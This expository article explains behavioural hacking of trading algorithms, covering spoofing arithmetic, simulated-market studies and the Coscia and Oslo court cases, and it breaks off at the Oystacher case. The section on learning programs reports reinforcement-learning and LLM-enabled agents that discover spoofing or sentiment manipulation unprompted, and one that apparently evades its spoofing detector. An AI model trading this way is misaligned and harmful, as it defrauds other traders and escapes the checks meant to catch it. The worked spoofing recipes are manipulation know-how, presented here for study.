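# Behavioural hacking of trading algorithms and what it implies for autonomous weapons

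## What it means to hack an algorithm's behaviour

Behavioural hacking means exploiting an automated system's predictable reactions from outside, without altering its code. The attacker learns how the system responds to its inputs, then arranges inputs that produce the desired response. Paul Scharre used the term in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) for a danger that armed forces would face if they fielded autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the example from finance, where the technique is still easiest to observe. Trading programs are numerous, they react to public data, and courts have examined the order records of people who tried to fool them.

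### The order book

Most large exchanges bring buyers and sellers together through an order book, a list of waiting buy orders (bids) and sell orders (offers) arranged by price. The invented order book below is for a futures contract, a binding agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a set date.

| Contracts waiting to buy | Price | Contracts waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| | 100.03 | 300 |
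| | 100.02 | 250 |
| | 100.01 | 200 |
| 200 | 100.00 | |
| 250 | 99.99 | |
| 300 | 99.98 | |

The best bid is 100.00 and the best offer is 100.01. The gap between them, here one cent, is the spread, and the halfway point is the mid-price. A trader in a hurry sends a market order, which trades at once at the best available price. *Boltzmann Price* (2025) explains that if the volume at that price runs out, the order moves on to the next price. A market order to buy 300 contracts would take all 200 at 100.01 and another 100 at 100.02. The best offer would then be 100.02, and the mid-price would have risen by half a cent.

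A patient trader posts an order and waits, and can withdraw it while waiting. *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025), a Seventh Circuit appeal ruling on three precious-metals traders, describes the rules on Globex, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange group's electronic platform. Trading there is anonymous, and a trader may cancel an order, or its unfilled part, at any time before it trades.

Most order cancellations are innocent. A market maker is a trader, usually an algorithm, that continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell. It earns the spread when it buys at 100.00 and sells at 100.01, but loses money when somebody takes its offer just before the price rises. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses this risk, known as adverse selection. To limit it, the market maker cancels and reposts its quotes whenever conditions change.

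Execution algorithms split a large order into small ones and trade them over time, because a large visible order tends to move the price against its owner. Traders also use iceberg orders to avoid this. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley* (2022) gives the example of a trader who wants a thousand contracts and shows only a hundred at a time.

### Reading the book as a forecast

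If a big order moves the price merely by being visible, then the book holds information about where the price will go next. The usual measure is order-book imbalance. With B contracts waiting at the best bid and S at the best offer, the imbalance is

I = (B − S) / (B + S)

which runs from −1 (only sellers) to +1 (only buyers). In the book above it is zero. If another 600 contracts joined the best bid, it would be (800 − 200) / 1,000, or 0.6.

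The title of *Understanding the worst-kept secret of high-frequency trading* (Pulido, Rosenbaum and Sfendourakis, 2023) comes from a remark the researcher Sasha Stoikov made about this measure's predictive power at a seminar in 2014. According to the paper, practitioners use imbalance to estimate what an asset is really worth at a given moment. One simple estimate weights the best offer by (1 + I) / 2 and the best bid by (1 − I) / 2. With an imbalance of 0.6, the estimate is 100.008, much nearer the offer than the bid.

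The forecast works, within limits. *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015) tested it on ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Imbalance considerably improved predictions of the next price move's direction for stocks with a large minimum price step, and moderately improved them for the rest. But in *Trade arrival dynamics and quote imbalance in a limit order book* (2013), the average move was well below the spread even when the book was very lopsided, so a trader who paid the spread to act on the signal alone would usually lose money. The signal is more useful to a trader who has to trade anyway and is choosing when. *RL-Exec* (2025), an execution algorithm for selling bitcoin, uses imbalance for roughly that purpose.

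In the model that Pulido and colleagues built, waiting orders predict price moves because the single market maker who posts them knows where the price is heading. Her best policy is to post volumes that lean in the same direction. If the price is about to rise, she has reason to offer few contracts for sale, since any sold at the current offer would be sold too cheaply. The imbalance between waiting buy and sell orders therefore results from informed traders protecting themselves. The model excludes manipulation because it assumes that posted volumes affect neither the price nor the arrival of other people's orders, although real traders do respond to posted volumes.

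*High-Frequency Trading Strategies* suggests that high-frequency traders, who trade by computer at very high speed, add orders to the thick side of the order book and trade against the thin side. In a book crowded with sell orders, this means they queue up to sell and also sell to the few remaining bidders, and both actions push the price down. *Tracking High-Frequency Trading Activity in China and Its Effects on Market Quality* (2026) adds that these traders tend to act when the imbalance is large and the spread is narrow, which keeps their costs low.

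Imbalance is only one of the signals that influence how the algorithms buy and sell. MacKenzie's *Material Signals* identifies the main classes of these signals, drawing on interviews with 194 market participants, 54 of them practitioners of high-frequency trading. An outsider might exploit any signal they can produce on demand, and imbalance is very easy to produce.

### Spoofing and layering

Spoofing is placing a buy or sell order while intending to cancel it before it trades. Layering is spoofing with several orders at successive prices on one side of the order book.

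Suppose a trader wants to buy 50 contracts in the invented market without paying 100.01. The trader posts a genuine bid for 50 at 100.00, then offers 900 contracts at 100.02 and another 900 at 100.03, with no intention of selling any. Across the three best prices on each side, offers now total 2,550 contracts and bids total 800. An algorithm that adds up all three levels computes an imbalance of −0.52, predicts a fall and sells at 100.00. The trader's bid fills after the earlier bids for 200 contracts at that price. The trader then cancels the 1,800 fake offers, having saved a cent a contract, and can use the same method in reverse to sell.

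In another version, the fake order improves on the current best price. FINRA's *Potential Manipulation Report*, a monthly notice that the US brokerage regulator sends to firms, describes this as "quote spoofing". Say the best bid is 100.00 and the best offer 100.05. The manipulator posts a fake offer at 100.03, and another seller matches it to stay competitive. The manipulator then cancels the fake offer and buys from that seller at 100.03, two cents below the original best offer.

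In the United States, a 2010 statute prohibits spoofing on futures exchanges, and the offence depends on intent. Guidance from the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), says that recklessness is not enough and that cancelling orders in good faith is lawful. Michael Coscia, the first high-frequency trader convicted of spoofing, argued on appeal that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader*. A high cancellation rate therefore proves little without a comparison. Prosecutors had such a comparison in the case against Gregg Smith. Across 100 trading episodes, 0.18% of the contracts in his alleged spoof orders traded, compared with 79.11% in the orders on the other side of the book.

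### Three ways to attack an automated system

Scharre listed six things that make failures more likely when an automated system has an adversary. Incomplete information, a faster pace and unforeseen interactions between rival systems can all do damage without anyone planning it. The other three, hacking, sending false data and behavioural hacking, are deliberate. Scharre calls sending false data "spoofing", but that is also the name of a market offence, so "false-data attack" is a clearer term.

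Hacking changes the system or seizes control of it. Scharre's example is a 2015 demonstration in which two hackers used software flaws to take over the steering, brakes and transmission of cars on the road. A false-data attack feeds the software untrue inputs without altering it. Scharre gives no example under that heading, but one later in the study fits. A soldier might dismiss a bogus radio order to attack friendly forces as a clumsy ruse, while a machine might obey it. Scharre's example of behavioural hacking is the London trader Navinder Sarao, whom US prosecutors charged in 2015 with market manipulation in connection with the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value in minutes.

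A fake order does not fit neatly into this scheme. The exchange reports that 900 contracts are on offer at 100.02, and the report is true, since anyone could buy them. But other traders wrongly conclude that somebody wants to sell. Cedric Chanu and James Vorley, two Deutsche Bank traders, argued on appeal that an order anyone could accept could not be a false statement. The Seventh Circuit agreed that a trader who places an order does not promise never to cancel it. But it held that an order signals an intention to trade, and that hiding a plan to cancel makes the signal a "half-truth". Spoofing is therefore behavioural hacking through a genuine input with a misleading message, and it becomes false data if the message is counted as part of the input. The difference matters in practice because authentication can expose a forged radio order but not a spoofer's order, which comes from an authorised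 trader through the proper channel.

Spoofing, as the law defines it, is not the same as behavioural hacking. The CFTC's definition includes submitting orders to overload an exchange's quotation system or to delay another person's trades. Those tactics disrupt the trading system and would work even against a program whose rule nobody had guessed. Conversely, a trader can trigger and exploit a program's predictable reaction with a purchase they fully intend to keep, which is not spoofing.

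### The attack in four steps

A complete behavioural hack has four steps: probe the target, infer its rule, supply the trigger and profit from the reaction.

Probing takes repeated access, which anybody with an exchange account has. A trader can post a small order, watch how the order book changes over the next fraction of a second, cancel and try again. Because Globex is anonymous, the trader will usually learn how the algorithms respond collectively, and less often which firm's program responded.

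An attacker can infer a rule only while it stays the same, and has to start again if the owner retunes the program. Whether a fake order works also depends on the rule's details. The 1,800 fake contracts in the example sway an algorithm that adds up three price levels, but a program that compares only the best bid and best offer would count 250 contracts to buy and 200 to sell and, if anything, predict a price rise. The simulated traders in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* buy or sell according to a running average of imbalance, and the slower that average adjusts, the longer a fake order would have to stay in the book to shift it.

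In practice a spoofer can skip much of this work, because the general rule is common knowledge. Milbank's *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets*, a law firm's guide, says in passing that some algorithms buy when buy orders outnumber sell orders and sell when the reverse holds. A colleague testified that Smith had said "size moves the market". Christopher Jordan, another of the traders in that Seventh Circuit ruling, told an FBI agent that he had spoofed partly "to outperform the algorithms". None of this required a model of any particular firm's program. Much spoofing is therefore a crude form of behavioural hacking that exploits a response many algorithms share, so its success is weaker evidence that an outsider can work out how one chosen system behaves and steer it.

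The trigger has to be easy to produce and carry little risk for the trader using it. Posting and cancelling orders is easy, but somebody may accept a fake order before it is cancelled. The same colleague recalled Smith complaining when that happened, and another witness saw Smith throw his glasses at the screen. Placing the fake orders a step or two behind the best price lowers the risk, but algorithms that use only the best price won't respond to them.

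Finally, the attacker needs a way to profit, normally a genuine order on the opposite side of the book. Without one, the attack only disturbs the price. The price move that an imbalance in the book predicts is usually smaller than the spread, so each attack gains little and attackers profit by repeating it. One former colleague told the jury that Smith and a fellow trader, Michael Nowak, spoofed at least several times a day.

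Ordinary competition contains most of these elements. Traders study one another's habits. A firm that detects an execution algorithm working through a large purchase may buy ahead of it, and a trader using an iceberg order hides its full size. But the firm is responding to real demand, and the trader wants the whole order to be filled. A behavioural hacker instead creates a signal to provoke a reaction, and if that signal is a spoof order, the hacker does not want it to be filled.

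People in the business have not always thought that difference important. MacKenzie (2022) records in *Spoofing* that the practice was once a valued skill in face-to-face trading. The defendants in the Smith case likened it to bluffing about one's position in a negotiation, which does not count as fraud. The Seventh Circuit rejected the comparison because a negotiator bluffs the other party directly, whereas a spoofer works through the market as a whole to deceive everyone who takes its prices to reflect real supply and demand.

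## Models and simulated markets: when a deceptive order pays

A fake order pays when the price move it causes is worth more than the risk that somebody accepts it. Both are hard to observe in a real market because public data do not show who posted an order or why. Researchers have therefore built models in which they set the risk, decide how the other traders behave and measure the profit.

### The arithmetic of a fake order

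Imbalance is again I = (B − S) / (B + S), where B and S are the volumes waiting to buy and to sell. Suppose 100 lots, the market's standard trading units, are waiting on each side, so I = 0. A trader who wants to buy 10 lots posts a fake order to sell 300, which lowers I to (100 − 400) / 500 = −0.6.

The value of that change depends on how closely prices follow the imbalance. Suppose quotes move one tick, the smallest price step, for each unit of I. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses this strong response as a stress setting. In that case, quotes fall by 0.6 ticks, which saves the trader 6 tick-lots on the purchase (a tick-lot is one tick of price on one lot). But if somebody buys the 300 lots and the price then rises two ticks, the trader loses 600 tick-lots. If p is the chance of a fill, the expected profit is roughly 6 − 600p, so the scheme loses money on average once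 p exceeds about 1%.

Making the fake order bigger doesn't help much. At 600 lots the imbalance is −0.75 and the saving rises only to 7.5 tick-lots, while the possible loss doubles, so the trader can tolerate a fill chance of only about 0.6%. A very small fake order doesn't work well either. *How Many Orders Does a Spoofer Need?*, a 2020 simulated-market study, reports that its spoofer profited by showing more fake orders than there were waiting orders in the book. A larger genuine trade helps most. If the trader could buy 100 lots at the lower price instead of 10, the saving would be 60 tick-lots and the trader could tolerate a fill chance of up to 10%.

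Tao, Day and colleagues (2020) modelled this trade-off in *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading*. In their simplest example, a trader wants two shares, on offer at 10 and 11. Buying at once costs 21. If the trader waits, all prices rise by one with probability p and otherwise fall by one, so the shares cost 19 + 4p on average. A fake sell order lowers the chance of a rise from p to p′. But with probability q the fake order trades, and the trader then has to buy back an extra share at a price one unit worse, which adds q to the average cost. The average total is 19 + 4p′ + q, so the fake order is better than simply waiting if it cuts the chance of a rise by more than a quarter of q.

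In the full model the trader also chooses how far from the best offer to place the fake order. If the book holds the same volume at every price on each side, and buy volume does not exceed sell volume, a fake order pays when

2ρμi(1 − i)w > ρQ + ν

On the left, ρ is the size of the genuine purchase relative to the volume on offer at each price, μ is the average price move, in ticks, that follows a completely one-sided book, i is the buy side's share of the waiting volume, and w measures how much orders at the chosen distance affect the price. On the right, Q is the chance that incoming market orders reach the fake order, and ν is how far they go past it on average. A fake order has the most effect when the book is balanced, because i(1 − i) is largest then.

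Tao and colleagues fitted the model to 2017 data on ten stocks from TMX, the company that runs the Toronto Stock Exchange. Their estimates of μ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 ticks, so even the most responsive stock moved less than half as far as the quotes in the 300-lot example. If μ is 0.4, the book is balanced, the purchase equals the volume at one price and the weight w is 0.2, the left side comes to 0.04. Since ν can't be smaller than Q, the chance of a fill has to be below 2%. By comparison, 0.18% of the contracts in the alleged spoof orders traded in the case against Gregg Smith.

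### Why fake orders sit behind the best price

Spoofers usually post the fake order a little behind the best price to reduce the risk of a fill. Fabre and Challet (2025) point out in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* that any execution algorithm looking for a discount on a large trade might take an order at the best price. But placing it further back may make it less persuasive, even to programs that read beyond the best prices.

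Studies disagree about how an order's distance from the best price changes its effect. Tao and colleagues found that, for their ten Canadian stocks, orders away from the best price had more influence on later price moves than orders at the best price. Fabre and Challet found the reverse for bitcoin and ether on Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. They trained a small neural network on a million orders from December 2022 to predict price moves over the next second, then added hypothetical orders to the data to see how the predictions changed. Orders of $50,000 or more, placed within a few basis points of the best price, generally changed the predictions most.

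A difference between the two markets may explain this. Tao and colleagues' model measures distance in price levels, which suits assets with large ticks, whereas bitcoin's ticks are so small that distance is practically continuous. Fabre and Challet also averaged over only ten randomly chosen moments for each combination of size and distance, so their estimate of how the effect fades is rough. Still, in both studies the spoofer needs a middle distance, where the order is unlikely to trade but is close enough to have an effect.

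Fabre and Challet then examined 88 million bitcoin orders posted on Coinbase over four days in December 2024. They calculated whether posting each one would have raised the expected profit of a trader with a genuine $100 order on the other side. Of the 8.6 million orders worth at least $4,500, 31% would have.

The test ignores intent, so an honest large order can pass, and this figure should not be read as the share of orders that were spoofs. The threshold is also low. A trader who waited for a $100 order to fill, instead of trading at once, avoided an exchange fee of five cents, and an order passes even if its expected gain is a fraction of a cent. Some of the orders do look suspicious. They came in bursts of identical round-number sizes, often spread over several prices, and were followed by trades on the opposite side. The large orders that passed stood 7.45 basis points from the best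 price on average, compared with 4.06 for the other large orders.

### Traders who expect spoofing

Tao and colleagues assume that nobody in the market suspects a spoofer. Real traders know that spoofing exists, so they might discount large orders that tend to vanish, or stop reading the order book.

*Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) shows why discounting is not enough. In its model, a market maker trades an asset that is worth either 1 or −1. Some traders know which, and the rest buy or sell for other reasons. Honest traders sometimes cancel orders because their needs have changed. A spoofer who wants to buy places a sell order, cancels it, then buys. The market maker knows that some traders do this but can't tell a spoofer's cancelled order from an honest one.

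A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the asset is worth either −1 or 1, and 75% of honest sell orders arrive when it is worth −1. A cancelled sell order known to be honest then implies an average value of 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1 = −0.5. Spoofers who post sell orders are really buyers, so 75% of their orders arrive when the asset is worth 1, which implies an average of +0.5. If one cancelled sell order in ten is a spoof, the average is 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.4. A sensible market maker trusts the order less but still cuts the price. Cancelled sell orders stop being informative only when half of them are spoofs.

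Spoofing therefore limits itself without dying out. Each additional spoofer makes cancelled orders less believable and reduces the profit for all of them, so the number of spoofers settles where the gain equals the expected penalty. Spoofing also depends on honest traders cancelling orders. If they never did, a cancelled order would have no influence on the price and spoofing would earn nothing. Williams and Skrzypacz conclude that high-frequency traders may attract spoofers to a market by cancelling so often, even if they never manipulate it themselves.

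The model also predicts that spoofing is most common where a moderate share of traders have inside knowledge of the asset's value. If very few do, orders carry little information and hardly move the price. If very many do, a sell order followed by a buy order looks suspicious, because an honest informed trader would not change direction. Spoofing slows the price's approach to the true value, widens spreads and makes returns more volatile, even though the market maker anticipates it.

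That account has a market maker who reasons perfectly. An agent-based model instead simulates many traders following simpler rules and records what happens. Wang and Wellman introduced one for spoofing in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (2017), and Wang, Hoang and colleagues expanded it in a 2021 paper with the same main title.

The simulated market has 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Some ignore the order book and price their orders from their own estimates of the asset's value. Others use recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid or offer at each price will trade, then choose the price with the best expected return. The spoofer keeps a fake buy order for 200 units one tick below the best bid. The order is very large for this market, where each side of the book holds an average of 12 units with 28 traders and 30 units with 65.

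Wang and colleagues ran each market twice, once with the fake order and once without, keeping everything else identical. The fake order raised prices in every setting, and by more in the smaller market. Where most traders were book-readers, the effect tended to grow, because each book-reader's higher bids appeared to confirm what the others had inferred from the fake order. In the 28-trader market, the book-readers together lost 184 units of trading gains, about 1% of the total available, while the traders who ignored the book gained 19.

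Spoofing added little to the spoofer's own profit. A trader who bought one unit cheaply and later resold it made 201.8 without spoofing and 206.1 with it. In the larger market the figures were 46.3 and 50.5. These gains assume no fill risk. The ordinary traders deal in single units and the spoofer reacts instantly, so the fake order can never trade. Even a small risk of having to take 200 units could cancel a gain of about four.

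The authors then let the ordinary traders choose among eleven strategies and looked for mixtures of strategies in which no trader would gain by switching. With a spoofer present, fewer traders read the order book, but in most settings some still did, because the book's real information about value was worth more to them than the occasional deception cost them. Markets with book-readers also produced larger total gains from trade than markets without them, whether or not a spoofer was present.

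Williams and Skrzypacz also leave out fill risk, since their spoofers can always cancel in time. Tao and colleagues include it but leave out the suspicion. A spoofer in a real market faces both, so each model probably overstates the profit.

### Can software find the attack by itself?

So far a human has designed the deception, but a program might arrive at it alone through reinforcement learning. With this method, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually favours those that earn more over time. Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) used reinforcement learning in *Learning Unfair Trading* to study when manipulation pays, but they built the manipulative strategies into their model.

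In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) left his program more to discover. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the current price, sell its holding, cancel its orders, refresh them or do nothing. It received a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares and whether selling them would meet its profit target. Its reward was trading profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. It traded in a simulated market with 1,000 traders who relied on their own valuations and ten who predicted prices from order-book imbalance.

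Byrd compared this learner with scripted traders and with restricted versions of itself. He measured spoofing with a neural network that was trained to recognise a scripted spoofer's orders and scored each sequence of 20 actions from 0 to 1.

| Simulated trader | Average daily profit | Average daily result of each imbalance trader, except the fastest | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted, honest | $517 | −$1,654 | 0.000 |
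| Scripted, spoofing | $48,627 | −$158,853 | 0.842 |
| Learner unable to post bids or cancel | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.000 |
| Learner with all six actions | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.755 |
| Learner with rewards cut for high spoofing scores | $19,987 | −$86,130 | 0.072 |

Nobody told the unrestricted learner to spoof, but it settled on a pattern that the detector scored almost as highly as the scripted version. It bought shares, posted bids that pushed the price up, sold the shares and cancelled the bids. The row above is for bids of 2,500 shares. With bids of 1,500, it made about twice as much.

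Together, the ten imbalance traders lost about $7 million a day, of which the learner gained less than 1%. Nearly all the rest went to traders who ignored the imbalance, much as in Wang and colleagues' market. The learner also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd attributes to fake bids that traded by accident.

Despite the low score in the last row, the imbalance traders still lost nearly fifty times as much as they did to the learner that could not post bids. The program may have found another way to exploit them that the detector did not recognise. Byrd acknowledges that this kind of training can discourage only behaviour that the detector picks up.

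Byrd's experiment limited how much the program had to discover. Byrd had supplied the necessary actions and had already used the scripted spoofer to check that they could be combined at a profit. The program's connection to the exchange was also more than 600 times faster than that of any imbalance trader, which made it easier to cancel in time. Trial and error served the same purpose as the probing and inference described in the previous section, but the program's targets never changed their rules.

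*Spoofing and Manipulating* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) approaches the question mathematically, with results that cover learning algorithms in general. It studies a market maker that learns how to quote. The market maker may learn to post misleading orders to bring its stock of the asset back to its target level and to complete a purchase and a sale more often. The higher its tolerance for the risk of holding the asset, the more often it spoofs. Two such market makers can also learn to coordinate their spoofing.

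The manipulation in this model comes from the sequence of actions, not from any single one, and it can occur without anyone intending it. Because US law makes intent part of the offence, Byrd suggests that a program that discovered spoofing by accident might not be breaking the current rules.

Cartea and colleagues also checked their conditions against Nasdaq data and concluded that an algorithm could learn to manipulate the order book there. This doesn't show that any algorithm has done so. Fabre and Challet object that mathematical models of this kind rely on the imbalance at the best prices, whereas almost none of the large orders that passed their own test were posted at those prices.

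A program may not need fake orders to manipulate a price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a trader that moves the price with real trades. In their market, a trade of size v shifts the price in proportion to v raised to the power 0.1, so small trades have a disproportionately large effect. Buying one unit in each of 20 steps raises the price by 20 times the effect of a single-unit trade, but selling all 20 at once lowers it by only about 1.35 times that effect. A trader can therefore profit by buying slowly and selling everything at once, if the extra cost of trading quickly is low enough.

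The learner's only inputs were the time, its holding and the price. After 500 practice sessions, it had found a profitable version of this scheme. A rival method used the correct equations but estimated their parameters from 500 sample trades, and it lost money on average. With 5,000 samples and a calm market, the rival did better than the learner.

Two details weaken the result. Tsaknaki and colleagues took their highest volatility setting, meant to be realistic, from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. At that level the learner's profit was indistinguishable from chance, and it became detectable only when they reduced volatility to less than a fifth of that level. Also, the learner bought first because of how they had written its reward. When they reversed a sign, it sold first.

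A formula sets the price in this model, with no other trader's algorithm involved, so the learner was exploiting the market's mechanics rather than a rival's behaviour. Tsaknaki and colleagues mention a closer match from 2020, in which Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves strategies by selection and random variation. The algorithm found a pump-and-dump scheme that worked because the simulated market contained trend-following traders.

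*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the false signal was social media posts about a stock. A learning trader chose how positive or negative each post should be, and a language model wrote it. A second trader bought or sold according to the mood of the posts. The learning trader was instructed only to maximise its reward. Its average daily profit across nine securities rose from about $533 without posting to about $803 with it, while the second trader's losses grew by 14%.

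Profit rose for seven of the nine securities, but it varied so much from day to day that the average is unreliable. Byrd also measured profit on the same market data that the learner had trained on. In an earlier test of the trader without posts, average profit fell from $533 on familiar data to $20 on new data. The experiment shows that a program can learn to exploit how another trader reads the market, but it provides little evidence of how much money the program would make.

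### What simulated markets cannot settle

Most of these models assume how other traders react. Byrd's imbalance traders respond to fake bids because he programmed them to trade on imbalance. The simulations show what follows from such a rule, but not how many real firms use it or what checks those firms have added.

Fitting a model to real data solves only part of the problem, because most orders in the data are presumably genuine. A genuine seller who fails to trade may well lower the price and try again, so some of the price fall that follows a large sell order may be the seller's own doing. An imbalance can also predict a price move simply because the people posting the orders know something, as Pulido and colleagues' model shows. A fake order is not followed by such price cuts or based on such knowledge, so it may move the price less than a genuine order of the same size.

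Data that identify individual accounts are more useful here. Wang and colleagues describe a study of the Korea Exchange by Lee, Eom and Park (2013), who could follow each investor's orders through the day. Some investors placed orders that were unlikely to trade, to make one side of the order book look heavier, and Lee and co-authors found that this spoofing was profitable. Tao and colleagues explain that the exchange published the total volume waiting on each side until the end of 2001, when it stopped doing so to try to curb the practice. Even these records can't show why another trader bought or sold at a given moment. If that trader was a program, the evidence is in its code and in the testimony of the people who ran it.

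## Court cases in which trading algorithms were outwitted

In the clearest court case of behavioural hacking, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, traded against a market-making program on the Oslo Stock Exchange in 2007 and 2008 without placing fake orders. The program was run by Timber Hill, a subsidiary of the US firm Interactive Brokers. Each man independently noticed that it changed its prices by the same amount after every trade, whatever the trade's size. According to the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, they used this discovery to trade shares in three lightly traded companies: the shipowners Wilh Wilhelmsen and Odfjell, and the energy company Hafslund.

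### Timber Hill's fixed price step

A market maker normally raises its prices after selling shares, in case the buyer knows something it doesn't. A purchase of 1,000 shares is stronger evidence of that than a purchase of ten, so it should raise the price more. Timber Hill's program raised its prices by the same amount whatever the size of the purchase, so a trader could push them up cheaply with a string of tiny purchases.

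In the invented example below, the program starts by bidding 99.90 kroner and offering shares at 100.10. It moves both prices by 0.10 after each trade.

| Trade | Price | Program's bid and offer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 100.10 | 100.00 and 100.20 |
| Buy 10 | 100.20 | 100.10 and 100.30 |
| Buy 10 | 100.30 | 100.20 and 100.40 |
| Buy 10 | 100.40 | 100.30 and 100.50 |
| Buy 10 | 100.50 | 100.40 and 100.60 |
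| Buy 10 | 100.60 | 100.50 and 100.70 |
| Sell 1,050 | 100.50 | 100.40 and 100.60 |

The trader pays 105,120 kroner for the shares and sells them for 105,525, a profit of 405 kroner before fees. Nearly all of it comes from the first 1,000 shares, and the trader buys the other 50 only to move the price. If each trade shifts the quotes by d and the spread is s, k small purchases after the large one leave a profit of (k + 1)d − s on every share in the large holding. Here the first small purchase brings the large holding to break-even, and each later one adds 0.10 kroner a share.

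The scheme fails if the price change depends on the size of the trade. If the program had moved its quotes by 0.10 for every 1,000 shares, the traders would have lost about 105 kroner on the same seven trades. The learning program in Tsaknaki and colleagues' simulated market found a similar scheme, but it exploited a formula for the whole market, whereas the Oslo traders exploited one firm's program.

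Larsen denied having planned to fool the program, but he found its rule "fairly obvious". In remarks quoted by Information Age, he explained that a few trades against the program were enough to show how it reacted. These were ordinary trades, so he could learn the rule and exploit it with the same kind of order.

The profits were modest. Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices* reports police estimates of about 250,000 kroner for Veiby and 160,000 for Larsen, from more than 2,200 transactions between November 2007 and March 2008, or less than 190 kroner a transaction. TradeWinds put the joint profit lower, at $50,000, or roughly 290,000 kroner at the exchange rate it used.

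The police argued that the trades had given a false impression of what the shares were worth, and in 2010 an Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave Veiby a 120-day suspended sentence and a fine of 165,000 kroner, and Larsen a 90-day suspended sentence and a fine of 105,000 kroner. Both men appealed and won. Prosecutors then took the case to Norway's highest court, according to Finextra.

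The Supreme Court of Norway (2012) acquitted the two men on 2 May 2012 by three votes to two. The majority accepted that the trades fell within the wording of two separate parts of the Securities Trading Act's rules on manipulation. But it applied a general reservation in Norwegian criminal law, under which conduct may match the wording of an offence and still be lawful. The majority gave weight to signs that the market generally accepted the method, and reasoned that the men had reacted to an inefficiency, had traded in complete openness and had given nobody incorrect information.

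Those reasons limit the ruling. It does not establish that a trader may exploit every program whose rule is predictable, and two of the five judges would not have gone even this far. The case is still unusually good evidence that behavioural hacking works, because two outsiders identified how one program behaved and steered it repeatedly, and the court described the rule they exploited. That rule was very crude, and the program applied it to shares that few other people were trading.

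### Coscia's decoy orders

US authorities have mostly pursued traders who used fake orders. The high-frequency trader Michael Coscia commissioned two programs called Flash Trader and Quote Trader and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. Judge Kenneth Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, the Seventh Circuit's decision on the appeal, describes one round of trading in copper futures, whose quoted prices move in steps of 5:

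1. Coscia offered five contracts at 32755, above the market price.
2. He posted large bids at 32740, then 32745, then 32750, and sold his five contracts at 32755.
3. He then bid for five contracts at 32750 and offered 184 contracts on the other side, first at 32770 and then at 32765.
4. He bought his five contracts at 32750 and immediately cancelled the large offers.

The round took about two-thirds of a second and earned one price step on five contracts. Coscia's programs did this tens of thousands of times and made $1.4 million, so a typical round earned tens of dollars.

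Coscia's large orders sometimes put up to $50 million at risk, so his programs had rules to keep those orders from trading. The programs cancelled them after a set number of milliseconds, as soon as somebody accepted part of one, or once the small order had traded in full. On the Intercontinental Exchange, where Coscia also used the programs, he traded on 0.5% of his 24,814 large orders, while about 52% of his 6,782 small ones filled. John Redman, a compliance director at that exchange, told the jury that other traders usually placed orders of roughly one size and cancelled them at one rate. That comparison weakened Coscia's point that high-frequency traders cancel nearly everything.

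Redman offered another measure, the average size of the orders a trader showed divided by the average size of the orders that filled. Coscia's ratio was about 1,600%, while other traders' ratios were generally between 91% and 264%. Prosecutors charged him only over his trading on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, but the jury heard these figures as evidence of how the programs worked.

Intent is usually the hardest part of a spoofing case to prove, but at Coscia's trial the jury heard from Jeremiah Park, who had written the software. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted to "get a reaction from the other algorithms".

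Coscia had also told the CFTC that he found the opportunity by watching the screen and noticing that "there was more trading done when one side was larger than the other". He had inferred a rule about the market as a whole and did not need to know whose programs were following it. When the regulator's lawyers asked why his programs cancelled large orders that were about to trade but not small ones, he answered that this was just how they were programmed. At trial he said they did so to reduce risk. His lawyer argued that the orders were real because anybody could have traded with them.

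Witnesses from three trading firms told the jury how much their firms had lost by trading with Coscia. Anand Twells of Citadel said his firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. Hovannes Dermenchyan of Teza Technologies said his lost $10,000 in an hour, and Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets said his "probably lost low hundreds of thousands of dollars".

These losses came from trading with Coscia, and some of the trades might have happened without the fake orders. The timing is better evidence that programs were reacting to those orders. In the copper example, both small orders filled within two-thirds of a second, which left a human trader hardly any time to notice the large orders and respond.

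The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge later sentenced him to three years in prison. On appeal he argued that the anti-spoofing law was too vague because Congress had put the word "spoofing" in quotation marks and referred to what was commonly known to the trade, but the trade had no settled definition. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in August 2017, finding that the law's own definition gave him clear enough notice.

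### Oystacher's flips

The CFTC accused Igor Oystacher, the founder of the Chicago firm 3Red Trading, of using a different method from Coscia's. Coscia's fake orders encouraged others to trade with a small order that was already waiting. Oystacher, who placed his orders by hand, allegedly attracted other traders to his own side of the order book and then traded against them.

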